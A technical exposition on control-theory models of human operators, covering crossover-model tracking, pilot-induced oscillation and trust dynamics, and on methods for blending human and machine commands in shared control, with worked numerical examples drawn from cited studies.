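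## How control theory models the human operator

An engineer needs a mathematical model of the driver to predict whether the driver and the machine will together stabilize a car or destabilize it. For a long time, building one looked hopeless. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, quote two early aeronautical researchers, W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan, who thought pilots were too adaptable for such an analysis because a pilot who flew one aircraft by certain rules would change them for the next, perhaps without noticing.

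During the Second World War, the engineer Arnold Tustin studied people aiming a power-driven gun and looked for a roughly linear law relating their movements to the aiming error. He described their behaviour as a linear response plus a remnant, the part that the linear response does not explain. Later researchers found that the way operators adapt follows a fairly simple pattern.

### The tracking experiments

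In the standard experiment, a person uses a stick to keep a moving mark on a fixed line. The display shows only the error, the difference between where the plant is and where it should be. The target's motion looks random, so the person can't learn the pattern and act in advance. The experimenter then changes how the plant responds to the stick and compares the recorded stick movements with the recorded error. In *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems*, McRuer, Graham and colleagues (1965) varied both the plant and the target's motion.

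McRuer and Krendel illustrate the results mainly with data from one professional instructor pilot, but the first row of this table comes from a different, relatively untrained person.

| What the stick sets | What the person's command resembled | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The error accumulated over time | 0.18 s |
| Speed | The error itself | 0.14 s |
| Speed, with a plant that also drifts away by itself | The error itself | 0.07 s |
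| Acceleration | The rate at which the error was changing | 0.43 s |

The person compensated for the plant's dynamics. When the stick sets speed, the plant adds up the commands into a position, so the person only needs to give a command proportional to the error. When the stick sets acceleration, as in a spacecraft without damping, the plant keeps moving after the command ends, so the person must respond to how fast the error is changing and start braking early. This anticipation takes time, which is why the delay was three times as long.

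The person's response therefore differed from plant to plant, but person and plant together behaved in much the same way each time. This is the crossover model:

Y_h(s)·Y_p(s) ≈ ω_c·e^(−τs)/s.

Y_h describes how the operator turns the error into a command, and Y_p describes how the plant turns the command into motion. The factor 1/s stands for accumulation over time, and e^(−τs) for a delay of τ seconds. Under this formula, the plant moves towards its target at a speed equal to ω_c times the error τ seconds earlier. This is the continuous-time version of the delayed lane model from the first section, with ω_c in place of k.

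### Gain, crossover frequency and phase margin

Gain is the size of a response relative to the error that caused it, and it depends on how quickly the error swings back and forth. The gain is high when the swings are slow, so the operator removes most of the error. It falls as the swings get faster, and once it is below 1, the corrections have little effect. The crossover frequency, ω_c, is the frequency at which the gain is 1, and it is roughly the frequency of the fastest motion the operator can follow. A crossover frequency of 4 radians per second (rad/s) corresponds to one full swing about every 1.6 seconds.

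Timing matters too. A correction that arrives half a cycle late, a lag of 180 degrees, pushes the plant in the direction in which it is already swinging. If the gain is 1 at that frequency, the swing sustains itself. The phase margin is the additional lag that the loop can tolerate at the crossover frequency before this happens. In the crossover model, accumulation uses up 90 of the 180 degrees and the delay uses up ω_c·τ radians, so

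phase margin = 90° − ω_c·τ·(180°/π).

For example, an operator with ω_c = 4 rad/s and τ = 0.25 s has a phase margin of about 33 degrees. If a slow radio link adds 0.1 s of delay, the margin falls to about 10 degrees and the plant swings for a long time after every disturbance. The margin reaches zero at a total delay of about 0.39 s, beyond which the loop is unstable. If the operator slows down to ω_c = 2 rad/s with the delay at 0.35 s, the margin recovers to about 50 degrees.

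Slowing down makes tracking less accurate. McRuer and Krendel derive an approximate rule for a target whose motion contains frequencies up to ω_i:

mean squared error / mean squared target motion ≈ (1/3)·(ω_i/ω_c)².

For ω_i = 1 rad/s, the typical error is about 14% of the typical target motion at a crossover frequency of 4 rad/s and about 29% at 2 rad/s. The operator in the example can keep the loop stable despite the longer delay, but only with twice the error.

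Measured values are of the same order. In the 1965 experiments, the fitted crossover frequency was 4.75 rad/s with a delay of 0.18 s when the stick set speed, and 3.25 rad/s with a delay of 0.33 s when it set acceleration. The formula gives phase margins of about 41 and 29 degrees. Other laboratories obtained similar curves for the same plants.

Operators also compensate for changes in the plant's gain. If the stick becomes twice as sensitive, they eventually move it half as far, and the crossover frequency stays the same. In the lane example from the first section, the driver's and the machine's corrections added up and made the loop unstable. The crossover model predicts that a real driver would ease off, but it only describes the driver's behavior once that adjustment is complete, which takes a few seconds.

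The model also fits poorly far from the crossover frequency. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) lists extensions for unstable plants, a wider range of frequencies and tasks with several loops. The participants in the experiments were well-trained, motivated men who gave the task their full attention, so the published values describe operators at their best. The display did not show what was coming next, whereas a driver can see a bend well before reaching it. The experimenter always told the participants what to aim for, but a machine that shares control may have to infer the goal.

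No linear model captures all of an operator's behaviour. *Passivity-based Semi-autonomous Rotational Motion Navigation for Rigid-body Networks* (2026) fitted one to a person who steered the orientation of a group of simulated bodies. In one setting, the fit was 69% on the data used to build the model and 66% on separate data, which the paper calls moderate. The small drop suggests that the model captured a real regularity in the person's behaviour, but the model left a good deal of that behaviour unexplained.

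### Pilot-induced oscillation

Sometimes a pilot's attempts to correct an aircraft's motion keep the aircraft swinging. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation. In the crossover model, a competent pilot and an aircraft that is stable by itself can produce this oscillation together if their combined delay is too long for the pilot's gain.

The National Research Council's *Details of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Examples* (1997) compares two aircraft configurations that pilots tested in flight. If the pilot responds only in proportion to the pitch error, the first would begin to oscillate at 6.17 rad/s and the second at 3.54 rad/s. The second had much more lag at high frequencies, so pilots had less room to increase their gain. On the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst, test pilots rated the first aircraft 2, 2 and 3 and the second 8, 10 and 8. They also experienced several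 oscillations with the second.

An aircraft's handling can also change from good to bad in the middle of a manoeuvre, because the motors that move its control surfaces have a maximum speed. The surfaces follow the pilot's commands closely until the commands exceed that speed, and then they fall behind. In the National Research Council's calculated example, the pilot starts with a phase margin of about 25 degrees in an aircraft with excellent handling. A demanding moment makes the pilot's movements 10 to 20% larger, which can be enough to reduce the margin to zero. The effect is the same as adding a delay of 0.12 s. For the operator with ω_c = 4 rad/s and τ = 0.25 s, that delay would leave a phase margin of about 5 degrees.

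This explains why such oscillations can start abruptly. The pilot sees a growing error and makes larger movements, which add more delay. Easing off would help, as in the example where the operator slowed to 2 rad/s, but the pilot would have to tolerate a larger error when the error already looks dangerous.

Higher gain can cause the same problem without extra delay. Many modern aircraft respond gently when the stick is near the centre and more strongly further out. In a demanding tracking task, the gain can typically rise by about 50% before an oscillation begins. The National Research Council calculates that if the outer part of the stick's range is three times as sensitive as the inner part, this happens once the pilot's movements go a third beyond the point where the sensitivity changes.

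Limits on how fast the control surfaces can move appear in almost all recorded severe cases of pilot-induced oscillation. It is less certain whether these limits start the oscillation or only make it worse, because few records are detailed enough to show how it began. *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Human Dynamic Behavior* (McRuer, 1995) also lists unsuitable gain and sudden changes in the pilot's behaviour or in the aircraft among the main causes.

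### When the plant suddenly changes

A damaged wing or a disengaged autopilot can change how an aircraft responds to the pilot's inputs within a second. The pilot keeps using the old control behaviour for a while, having not yet seen that it no longer works.

Suppose the stick has been setting speed and now sets acceleration. An operator who still responds only in proportion to the error can't stabilise this plant at any gain, because the plant alone contributes 180 degrees of lag and the operator's delay adds more. With the earlier gain of 4 and delay of 0.25 s, the swings double in size about every 1.6 seconds. The operator has to start responding to the error's rate of change before the swings become too large.

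*Online Identification and Detection of Manual Control Adaptation with Recursive Time Series* (Plaetinck, Pool and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a computer can detect this adaptation as it happens. Eight participants did tracking runs of about 82 seconds. Halfway through some runs, the plant changed from responding roughly like a speed control to responding more like an acceleration control. The change took either about 0.35 seconds or about 15 seconds. Participants pressed a button when they noticed it.

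Meanwhile, a program re-estimated each participant's response 100 times a second. It reported an adaptation when the estimated response to the error, or to its rate of change, left its usual range and stayed outside for a set time. Plaetinck and colleagues compared two ways of defining the usual range, from earlier runs with a constant plant or from a moving average. The participants detected the changes more accurately than either method, but when the methods were right, they were often faster than the participants. People may therefore start to adapt before they can report that anything has changed, although pressing a button also takes time. The program is not yet reliable enough for an assistance system that adjusts itself to the pilot, and Plaetinck and colleagues say it needs improvement.

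Ronald Hess tried to predict the adaptation with a model in which the simulated pilot monitors an error signal and adapts when the signal reaches three times its usual size. The pilot's gains then change in proportion to the error until the loop is stable again. In *Using the Hess Adaptive Pilot Model for Modeling Human Operator's Control Adaptations*, Jakimovska, Pool and colleagues (2023) compared this model with data from ten participants who had followed a visible target while the plant changed in either direction. They first had to add a reaction delay to the model.

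When the plant became harder to control, the model could reproduce how participants behaved during the change, but it could be made to adapt only for those whose crossover frequency beforehand was above 0.9 rad/s. When the plant became easier to control, the model failed for everyone, because tracking did not get noticeably worse and so did not trigger the adaptation. People evidently also use cues other than worsening tracking. In shared control, the model may therefore describe a driver whose assistance switches off, which makes the task harder, but not one whose assistance switches on.

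In *Predicting Human Control Adaptation from Statistical Variations in Tracking Error*, van Ham, Pool and Mulder tested an older model, the supervisory control algorithm, with six skilled participants. This algorithm also relies on a trigger, which requires the tracking error or its rate of change to exceed a limit, so an easier plant would probably cause the same difficulty. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) instead lets the simulated pilot adjust itself so that pilot and plant together behave like the crossover model even when the plant is uncertain.

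### Intermittent control

The crossover model assumes that the operator corrects continuously, whereas the psychologist Kenneth Craik, in a paper published posthumously in 1947, described the human operator as "an intermittent correction servo", a controller that acts in separate bursts. A driver, for example, turns the wheel a little, waits to see the effect, then turns it again. Craik's colleague Margaret Vince connected this with the psychological refractory period, the short time after one response when a person is slow to begin another. Later experiments on hand movements indicated that events, rather than a regular internal clock, set the timing of the bursts.

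McRuer and Krendel's records also contain signs of this. When the stick set acceleration, the operators' movements looked more like separate pulses, and the stick spent more time to either side than near the centre.

An intermittent model typically has a threshold and a minimum interval between corrections. Suppose a driver acts only when the car is more than 20 cm from the lane centre and cannot begin a new correction for 0.3 s after starting the last one. If the car drifts from the centre at 5 cm per second, the driver does nothing for four seconds, whereas a linear model would predict small corrections throughout. If a gust hits just after a correction has begun, the driver's response is delayed by up to 0.3 s on top of the normal reaction delay. For gusts at random moments within that interval, the average added delay is 0.15 s, slightly more than the extra delay that made the example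 loop unstable.

The intermittent model therefore predicts pauses, and that two disturbances are harder to handle in quick succession than far apart. In a fast tracking task, the corrections follow one another so closely that the simpler crossover model may do just as well. The threshold is also hard to know in advance, because a driver may accept 20 cm on an empty road but only 5 cm beside a lorry.

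### Trust and workload as slowly changing states

An operator's gain and delay can also change over minutes or hours. McRuer and Krendel describe a test for this called the critical task. The operator stabilises a plant that diverges by itself, and the experimenter makes it diverge faster and faster until the operator loses control. The plant's rate of divergence at that point indicates the operator's effective delay. Laboratories have used the test to study fatigue, alcohol, noise and heat.

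A model can include workload in the same way, as a state that rises with task demands, falls during rest and changes the delay. If a second task adds 0.1 s to the delay of the operator in the example, the phase margin falls from 33 to 10 degrees unless the operator slows down. Such a model predicts that an overloaded operator will track less accurately or come closer to oscillation. It fails when the operator drops a task, because the load then falls while performance on the dropped task collapses.

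Trust changes mostly with experience of the machine. A simple dynamic model gives it a value T between 0 and 1 and updates it after each trip:

T(n+1) = T(n) + a·(q(n) − T(n)).

Here q is 1 if the machine worked and 0 if it failed, and a sets how quickly trust changes. With invented values of a = 0.1 and an initial trust of 0.5, twenty good trips raise T to 0.94. One failure lowers it to 0.85, and recovery takes nine more good trips. If failures count three times as much as successes, recovery takes 17 trips. To predict behaviour, the designer adds a rule, such as that the driver switches the system off when T falls below 0.6.

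The model explains why drivers may keep avoiding a system for some time after its maker has repaired it, but it is much less useful for very reliable machines. In the long run T settles near the machine's success rate, which is 0.99 for a machine that fails once in 100 trips and 0.999 for one that fails once in 1,000. A driver would behave almost the same at those two values, although the risk differs by a factor of ten. T also cannot be observed directly, because a driver may leave the system on out of trust, tiredness or habit, and the record of the switch is the same in each case.

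A machine that estimates such hidden states can do harm if it assumes they are constant. *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator* (2026) simulated a controller that inferred which senses its operator was relying on and adapted to them. When the operator changed, the controller kept its first estimate and did worse than a controller with fixed settings. A version that let its estimate drift slightly regained the advantage, with a modest drawback. The advantage also disappeared when the controller relied on a signal that carried no information about the operator. The simulation did not model trust or workload, but an estimate of trust could go wrong in the same ways if it never changed or was based on an uninformative signal.

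### From steering to monitoring

The tracking models work only when the operator is controlling the machine. Engineers estimate the operator's gain and delay by comparing the error with the operator's commands, but a driver who only watches a machine keep its lane gives no commands. The steering record therefore cannot be used to tell whether the driver is attentive or asleep until something goes wrong.

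Intermittent control describes a monitor more closely, since it allows for long periods of watching without action. But it assumes that the person sees the error cross the threshold, and a monitor may be looking elsewhere. A trust model may predict that drivers check less often after months without a failure, but it cannot predict whether a particular driver will notice a particular fault. The quarter-second delay in the tracking example also cannot be used as the time a driver needs to take over from a machine, because it applies to someone whose eyes and hands are already on the task.

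## Combining human and machine commands in one input

The front wheels of a car can point in only one direction at a time. When a driver and a machine both steer, some rule of arbitration has to turn their two commands into one. The simplest is linear blending, which takes a weighted average:

u = (1 − α)·u_h + α·u_m.

As before, u_h is the human's command and u_m the machine's. The machine's weight, α, ranges from 0, where the human steers alone, to 1, where the machine does. If the driver steers 8 degrees to the left, the machine steers straight ahead and α is 0.25, the wheels turn 6 degrees to the left. (Numbers in the worked examples are invented unless they come from a named experiment.) Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 robotics papers on shared control and found blending in 32, making it the second most common approach after optimisation.

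The weights add up to 1, so the blended command is never larger than the larger of the two originals. In the lane example from the first section, setting α = 0.5 reduces the combined correction from 2.4 times the error to 1.2, which makes the loop stable. But each party now has only half its usual effect. If the machine fails and sends a command of zero, the car responds to the steering wheel half as much as usual until somebody changes α.

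### Fixed weights

With a fixed α, the machine reduces the operator's errors by a constant proportion. Suppose a gripper has to arrive within 1 cm of a bottle and the machine's command is exactly right. At α = 0.5, the operator can be off by 2 cm and still succeed. If instead the machine is off by 10 cm, the operator has to aim 10 cm to the opposite side of the bottle.

Many older designs amount to blending, even if their inventors described them differently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, give the example of potential fields, which push a robot away from obstacles and are mathematically a blend of the operator's command and an avoidance command at a constant weight. Virtual fixtures, which hold a tool close to a planned path, blend the operator's command with its nearest equivalent on the path. The weight can also differ between directions of movement,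 which Bowman and others investigated, according to Hagenow and colleagues. A machine could then largely control a gripper's orientation and leave its position to the operator.

A fixed weight α is right only if the machine is always equally reliable. Most research on blending therefore concerns rules for changing α during the task.

### Weighting by confidence

Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that α should depend on how confident the machine is in its prediction of what the operator is trying to do. They called the general scheme policy blending. One of their measures of confidence uses the distance d to the predicted goal:

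c = max(0, 1 − d/D),

where D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. With D = 50 cm, confidence is 0.2 when the hand is 40 cm from the predicted object and 0.8 when it is 10 cm away. The designer then decides how α should rise with c. A timid rule keeps α low even at high confidence, and an aggressive one makes α large even when the machine is unsure.

Eight students tested both the timid and the aggressive rule, controlling a robot arm by moving their bodies in front of a tracking camera. They had to make the robot grasp the farther of two objects on a table. In half the trials, the researchers told the robot which object was the target. In the other half, the robot predicted whichever object was closer, so it was wrong until the student's movements came nearer to the correct one. The timid rule never gave the robot full control, while the aggressive rule gave it full control as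 soon as confidence passed a threshold.

A task took about 28 seconds on average. Trials with a wrong prediction took 30.1 seconds longer than trials with a right one, and the aggressive rule took 19.4 seconds longer than the timid one overall. But when the object was hard to reach and the robot was right, every student was faster with the aggressive rule. Dragan and Srinivasa calculated that aggressive assistance saves time overall if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. This implies that aggressive assistance lost about five times as much time when the robot was wrong as it saved when the robot was right. The 16% figure comes from eight people and one task, so another robot would need its own estimate.

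The students mostly preferred whichever robot was faster. But on easy tasks where the robot predicted correctly, some preferred the timid robot although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's movements without noticing that they had lost control. The results may explain why users preferred full autonomy in one earlier study and manual control in another. The first study involved a complex planning problem and the second ordinary grasping, where autonomy saved little time. In the journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that arbitration should also depend on the machine's confidence in the user and on the particular user.

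Blending can also stop a robot if the weighted commands cancel out. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the operator can always escape by giving a different command, unless the machine exactly cancels every possible command. In practice, the students operating the robot tended to oppose it when it was heading for the wrong object, which lowered its confidence and returned control to them.

Some designers limit α so that the operator always has some influence. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) sets the maximum at 0.8. However, this may not be enough for the operator to override the machine. If the operator commands full speed backwards and the machine commands full speed forwards, the blended command is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the robot continues forwards at 60% of full speed until the machine's confidence falls.

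The machine can also be highly confident in the wrong goal when the right one is missing from its list of possible goals. Suppose an operator reaches for a spoon that is not on the list. The movement fits the cup poorly and the plate even worse, so the machine assigns the cup a probability of 95%. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) identifies this problem and instead bases α on how well the movement fits the most likely goal in absolute terms. In the example, the machine would then have little confidence in any goal and leave control with the operator.

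*BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for correcting a robot that learns by imitation, gives the human's command more weight when the robot's learned policy is uncertain, when the human's command differs from the robot's, or when the human pushes hard. It smooths these changes so that the person has time to react. Giving more weight to a person who disagrees makes sense when that person is the robot's teacher. In a car, the same rule would be dangerous because it would give the most authority to a driver who wakes with a start and jerks the wheel.

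### Weighting by the risk of failure

Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, set the weight from the probability that the automation will fail:

α = 1 − P(failure).

The intended application was aircraft production, where a robot may have to drill or insert something at a location that differs slightly from the plans. In the experiment, a robot arm had to put a peg into a hole. The robot followed a path computed in advance and could not see the hole. The operator watched a camera image and moved a handle that pushed back with simulated forces. The system blended the handle's position with the robot's planned position.

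The robot's estimate of the surface height had a standard deviation of 10 mm, so the risk of unexpected contact grew as the peg approached. Under the formula, α is 0.98 when the peg is 20 mm above the expected surface, 0.84 at 10 mm and 0.5 at the surface itself. The machine therefore had most of the control during the approach, and the operator gained influence towards the end.

This is the reverse of Dragan and Srinivasa's distance rule, which gives the machine more weight near the goal. Both rules make sense because the robots are uncertain about different things. Dragan and Srinivasa's robot has the objects' locations but is uncertain which one the person wants, and this becomes clear as it gets closer. Owan and colleagues' robot is certain about the task but not its exact location, which matters most at the moment of contact.

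One operator who knew the system did 70 runs with shared control, and the robot did 70 runs alone. The researchers shifted the hole sideways by up to 30 mm.

| | Robot alone | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sideways error tolerated | 6 mm | 30 mm |
| Mean time | 4.52 s | 5.79 s |
| Standard deviation of the time | 0.18 s | 0.93 s |

When the error exceeded 6 mm, the robot alone failed more often than it succeeded. With shared control, every run succeeded, even at 30 mm, the largest error tried, so the real limit may be higher. Shared control took 28% longer.

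The comparison shows that a person who can see the hole helps a robot that can't. It does not show synergy, because nobody measured how the operator performed without the robot, and a robot with its own camera might not have needed the operator. Small evaluations are common in this field. Of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 41 had fewer than two participants, and the median among the larger studies was 10.

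In the experiment, α flickered when the human's and the machine's positions differed widely near the surface, because each change in α moved the peg and each movement changed α. Owan and colleagues stopped this with a filter that let α change only gradually, with a time constant of 0.08 seconds.

The extension to several independent kinds of failure is less convincing. It multiplies the probabilities of the failures and subtracts the product from 1. With two failures that each have a probability of 0.5, this gives the machine a weight of 0.75, more than the 0.5 it would get if only one of them could occur. But the product is the probability that all the failures occur together. If any single failure would ruin the task, the machine's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and its weight α should fall to that value.

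### Two safe commands can make an unsafe one

All of these rules assume that a compromise between two good commands is also good. Suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead. The human steers to pass 2 m to the left of its centre and the machine steers to pass 2 m to the right. Either would be safe. With α = 0.5, the blended command is

0.5·(+2) + 0.5·(−2) = 0,

and the vehicle drives straight into the obstacle.

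If the vehicle has to stay at least 1 m from the obstacle's centre, every α between 0.25 and 0.75 causes a collision. Smoothing doesn't help and can do harm, because a weight that shifts gradually from the human to the machine has to pass through this range.

Linear blending can fail because of the shape of the set of safe commands. In an empty lane, the safe positions form one interval, so any average of two safe positions is also safe. A set with this property is called convex. An obstacle splits the safe positions into two intervals, which makes the set non-convex, and an average of a position from each may fall into the gap between them. Linear blending is therefore reliable when the set is convex, as with small corrections within a lane, but can fail whenever there are two ways around an obstacle.

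Some commands cannot be averaged, such as "up" from the human and "right" from the machine. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) therefore blends probabilities, so that the robot goes up with one probability and right with another. In the obstacle example, this would send the vehicle left half the time and right half the time, both of which are safe. But the vehicle has to keep to its choice, because if it chooses again at random every tenth of a second, the turns largely cancel out and it again heads for the obstacle.

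### Inferring one joint plan

Pete Trautman, an engineer, has argued that averaging should be replaced altogether. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, treats the human's command as evidence of the path the human has in mind. The machine considers many pairs of paths, one that the human may intend (h) and one that the vehicle could take (r), and looks for the most probable pair:

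p(h, r) ∝ A(h, r) · p(h) · p(r).

The term p(h) is the probability of the human's path given the commands so far, and p(r) is high for vehicle paths that are safe and efficient. A(h, r) measures agreement, which falls as the two paths move apart. The full version also predicts how other people nearby will move.

In the obstacle example, suppose the machine gives the right path a probability of 0.6 and the left path 0.4, while the human is steering left. Trautman's formula for agreement is exp(−(h − r)²/(2γ)), where a small γ makes the vehicle follow the human's command closely. With γ = 4, agreement is 1 for the left path, where h and r are both 2 m, and exp(−2) ≈ 0.14 for the right path, where they are 4 m apart. Multiplying probability by agreement gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the left path and 0.6 × 0.14 ≈ 0.08 for the right, so the vehicle goes left. The product is almost zero for the path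 through the middle, because p(r) is close to zero there.

The machine can still overrule the human. If it gives the right-hand path a probability of 0.9, that path scores 0.12 and the left-hand path scores 0.1. The vehicle then passes on the right without a collision, against the human's wishes.

Trautman proved that linear blending is a special case of this method. If the machine takes the human's command literally and has only one plan, with bell-shaped uncertainty around it, then the most probable joint plan is a weighted average. The machine's weight is

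α = γ/(γ + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of its plan. With γ = 4 and σ² = 1, α is 0.8. Once there are several good paths, the average is no longer the best solution in general.

He also criticised methods, such as Dragan and Srinivasa's, that infer the operator's goal before blending the human and machine commands. These methods use the operator's movements to infer the goal, plan for that goal, and then average the plan with the same movements, so they count the evidence twice. A designer could reduce the human's weight to compensate, but Trautman saw no principled way to calculate by how much.

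A joint model also needs no separate rule for unreliable operators. In *A Unified Approach to 3 Basic Challenges in Shared Autonomy* (2015), Trautman describes a remote vehicle whose video takes one second to reach the operator and whose commands take another second to return, so each command is based on a scene two seconds old when it arrives. A vehicle that obeyed such a command exactly could become unstable, but the command still contains some information about where the operator wants to go. As the command ages, the joint model becomes less certain of the operator's intended path and gives the command less influence. This works only if the model of the operator's reliability is realistic, since the system will follow bad commands if the model overestimates reliability and ignore good ones if it underestimates it.

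If a blending system includes a guard that rejects dangerous commands, the guard may also reject useful ones. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) illustrates this with an imagined case. A robot waits in a corridor full of people. The operator hears a lift arriving, knows the crowd is about to clear, and steers straight ahead. The guard detects only the crowd and rejects the command, so the robot moves to the side of the corridor and gets stuck between the people and the lift. A joint planner would keep the path through the crowd as an unlikely option, and the operator's command would make it the preferred one.

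These are thought experiments, and the 2015 paper on assistive planning states that it contains no experiments. Its proof shows that blending often misses the plan that is best according to the joint model, but that plan can also lead to a collision if the model leaves out an obstacle. However, *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency* (2018) reports a validation study with 12 participants and a user study with 14, in places unknown to both operator and machine. Blended control could prevent collisions and improve the operators' performance without ever taking over completely. Blending is certain to fail in the obstacle example, but how often this failure occurs depends on how often the human and the machine choose different sides.

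Blending at a higher level may avoid some of these cases. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* combines human and machine input to select an intelligent wheelchair's next nearby destination, and leaves the motor commands to the machine. This is meant to make the wheelchair more responsive in cluttered rooms, where assistance often takes control away from the person at critical moments.

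### Forces on a shared wheel or handle

In the methods described so far, software changes the command after the human gives it. In haptic shared control, a motor turns the steering wheel or pushes the handle while the person holds it. The car follows the position of the wheel, and the driver feels what the machine is doing.

The simplest model treats each party as a spring. Suppose a driver tries to hold the wheel at 10 degrees with a stiffness of 0.3 newton metres (N·m) per degree, and the machine pulls it towards 0 degrees with a stiffness of 0.1 N·m per degree. The wheel comes to rest at 7.5 degrees, where each exerts 0.75 N·m against the other. This is again a weighted average, with α = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. But the driver can now change α without pressing a button. Tensing the arms to 0.7 N·m per degree moves the wheel to 8.75 degrees, and relaxing them to 0.1 N·m per degree moves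 it to 5 degrees.

The springs do not solve the obstacle problem, since the wheel still stays straight if the driver and the machine steer in opposite directions with equal stiffness. However, the driver feels the resistance at once and can give way or push harder. With software blending, the driver may first notice the disagreement from how the car moves.

The stiffness of the guidance can also indicate the machine's confidence. In the peg experiment, Owan and colleagues made the handle pull towards the robot's planned path with a stiffness that rose with α from 10 to 75 newtons per metre. They chose these limits by testing how fast a practised user reached a target. The user was fastest at 75 newtons per metre when the robot's plan had no error, and at 10 when it had an error of 30 mm. Because strong guidance delays the operator when the plan is wrong, there is good reason to weaken it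 when failure is likely.

In one run, the hole was 20 mm from where the plan placed it. The operator at first followed the robot's path closely. After about 4.2 seconds, the camera showed that the path was wrong. The operator then steered away from it against the now weaker force and inserted the peg at 5.4 seconds.

Frank Flemisch and others have compared such arrangements to riding a horse, as Inga and colleagues recount. The rider controls the horse closely with a tight rein and lets it find more of the way itself with a loose one. Similarly, a driver could choose how much to leave to the car and feel through the wheel which setting applies.

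### When the two push against each other

According to Inga and colleagues, models of shared control usually assume that both parties have the same target. If they don't, they end up with a compromise, as in the cyclist example from the first section, and on a shared handle they also have to keep pushing to hold it there. Take a handle that moves at a speed proportional to the total force on it:

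x' = u_h + u_m.

Here x is the handle's position in metres, x' is its speed, and the forces are in newtons (N). The human wants the handle at 0 and the machine pulls it towards 0.4 m:

u_h = −2x, u_m = −6(x − 0.4).

The handle stops when the forces add up to zero. This gives −8x + 2.4 = 0, so x = 0.3. The human then pushes with −0.6 N and the machine with +0.6 N for as long as both hold on. The handle's logged position doesn't change during this time, so engineers have to measure the forces to detect the conflict.

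Overriding the machine by pushing harder takes a lot of force. If the human doubles their gain to 4, the handle moves only from 0.3 to 0.24 m, but the force rises to 0.96 N. Bringing the handle to 0 takes 2.4 N, four times the original force. The conflict is worse if both parties keep increasing their force until their own error disappears. No position removes both errors, so the forces grow until the person tires or the motor reaches its limit.

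Driving studies have found both the benefit of haptic shared control and signs of this conflict. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of vibration cues for drivers, summarises several of them, including a test by Tsoi and others (2010) of a system that kept the car in its lane and also supported lane changes. At the start of a lane change, the torque on the steering wheel was higher than under manual control, perhaps because the machine was still holding the car in the old lane. Drivers still kept to the lane better with the system and reported feeling comfortable and in control. The conflict was probably brief, since the machine then switched its target to the new lane, matching the driver's.

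Mulder and Abbink (2011) tested drivers who had 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle. The drivers hit it in 15.2% of cases with haptic shared control and in 21.2% with manual control. When time is this short, a torque on the wheel helps because it already begins the correct movement, whereas a warning sound leaves the driver to work out what to do.

### Shared control as a game

In the handle example, both parties kept their gains fixed. Real operators adapt, as the tracking experiments showed, and a machine can adapt too. Engineers model this as a differential game, in which two controllers act on the same changing state and each minimises its own cost function, given the other's strategy. When neither can lower its cost by changing its strategy alone, they have reached a Nash equilibrium.

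Let both parties first have the same target, x = 0. At each moment the human pays a cost of q_h·x² + u_h² and the machine a cost of q_m·x² + u_m², and each tries to minimise its total over time. The numbers q_h and q_m state how much an error matters to each party compared with effort. If the human responds with u_h = −k_h·x and the machine with u_m = −k_m·x, the two gains are in equilibrium when

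q_h = k_h² + 2·k_h·k_m and q_m = k_m² + 2·k_h·k_m.

The gains of 2 and 6 from the handle example fit q_h = 28 and q_m = 60. A human with q_h = 28 would use a gain of √28, or about 5.3, when working alone, but uses a gain of only 2 with the machine's help. The human cares about the error as much as before but leaves most of the correction to the machine.

This matters for a machine that estimates the human's cost function from the human's behaviour. If it observes a gain of 2 and assumes that the human is acting alone, it estimates the human's weight on the error as q_h = 2² = 4, a seventh of the true value. To estimate the weight correctly, it has to account for its own influence on the human.

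Once the machine has a good estimate, it can choose its own gain accordingly. In this table, it keeps the combined gain at 8.

| Human's q_h | Human's gain alone | Machine's gain | Human's gain with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.9 | 7 | 1 |
| 28 | 5.3 | 6 | 2 |
| 48 | 6.9 | 4 | 4 |

The less the human cares about the error, the more the machine does, while the handle responds the same way throughout. Other designs may call for the opposite. Hagenow and colleagues mention that Pezeshki and others used game theory to set the gains and stiffness of a rehabilitation robot. A therapist might want such a robot to leave work to the patient. If the machine's gain in the middle row drops from 6 to 1, the model predicts that the patient's gain will rise from 2 to about 4.4, provided the patient is strong enough.

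A game does not remove a conflict between different targets, and can even make it worse. Let the human again aim for 0 and the machine for 0.4 m, with q_h = 28 and q_m = 60, and let each minimise its average cost. The equilibrium strategies are approximately

u_h = −2x − 0.92 and u_m = −6x + 3.69.

The handle now stops at 0.35 m, where the two pull against each other with 1.6 N, almost three times as hard as before. Each has learned that the other resists, and compensates by pulling towards a point beyond its real target. The machine acts as if its target were 0.62 m and the human as if theirs were −0.46 m. If both let go at 0.35 m, the handle would stay there and both would save the effort. But if one lets go first, the handle moves in the other's direction.

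To end the conflict, the machine has to find out what the human is aiming for and give way when appropriate. It cannot identify the target from a steady force alone. In the first version of the handle example, the human pushed with −0.6 N at 0.3 m. Either a person with a gain of 2 and a target of 0 or a person with a gain of 6 and a target of 0.2 m would do this. A bump that moves the handle by 0.1 m would distinguish them, because the first person's force would change by 0.2 N and the second person's by 0.6 N. This test assumes that the person's strategy stays constant during the measurement, which is unlikely for a driver who is still getting used to the car.

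## Inferring the operator's goal, and how that changes what the operator can do

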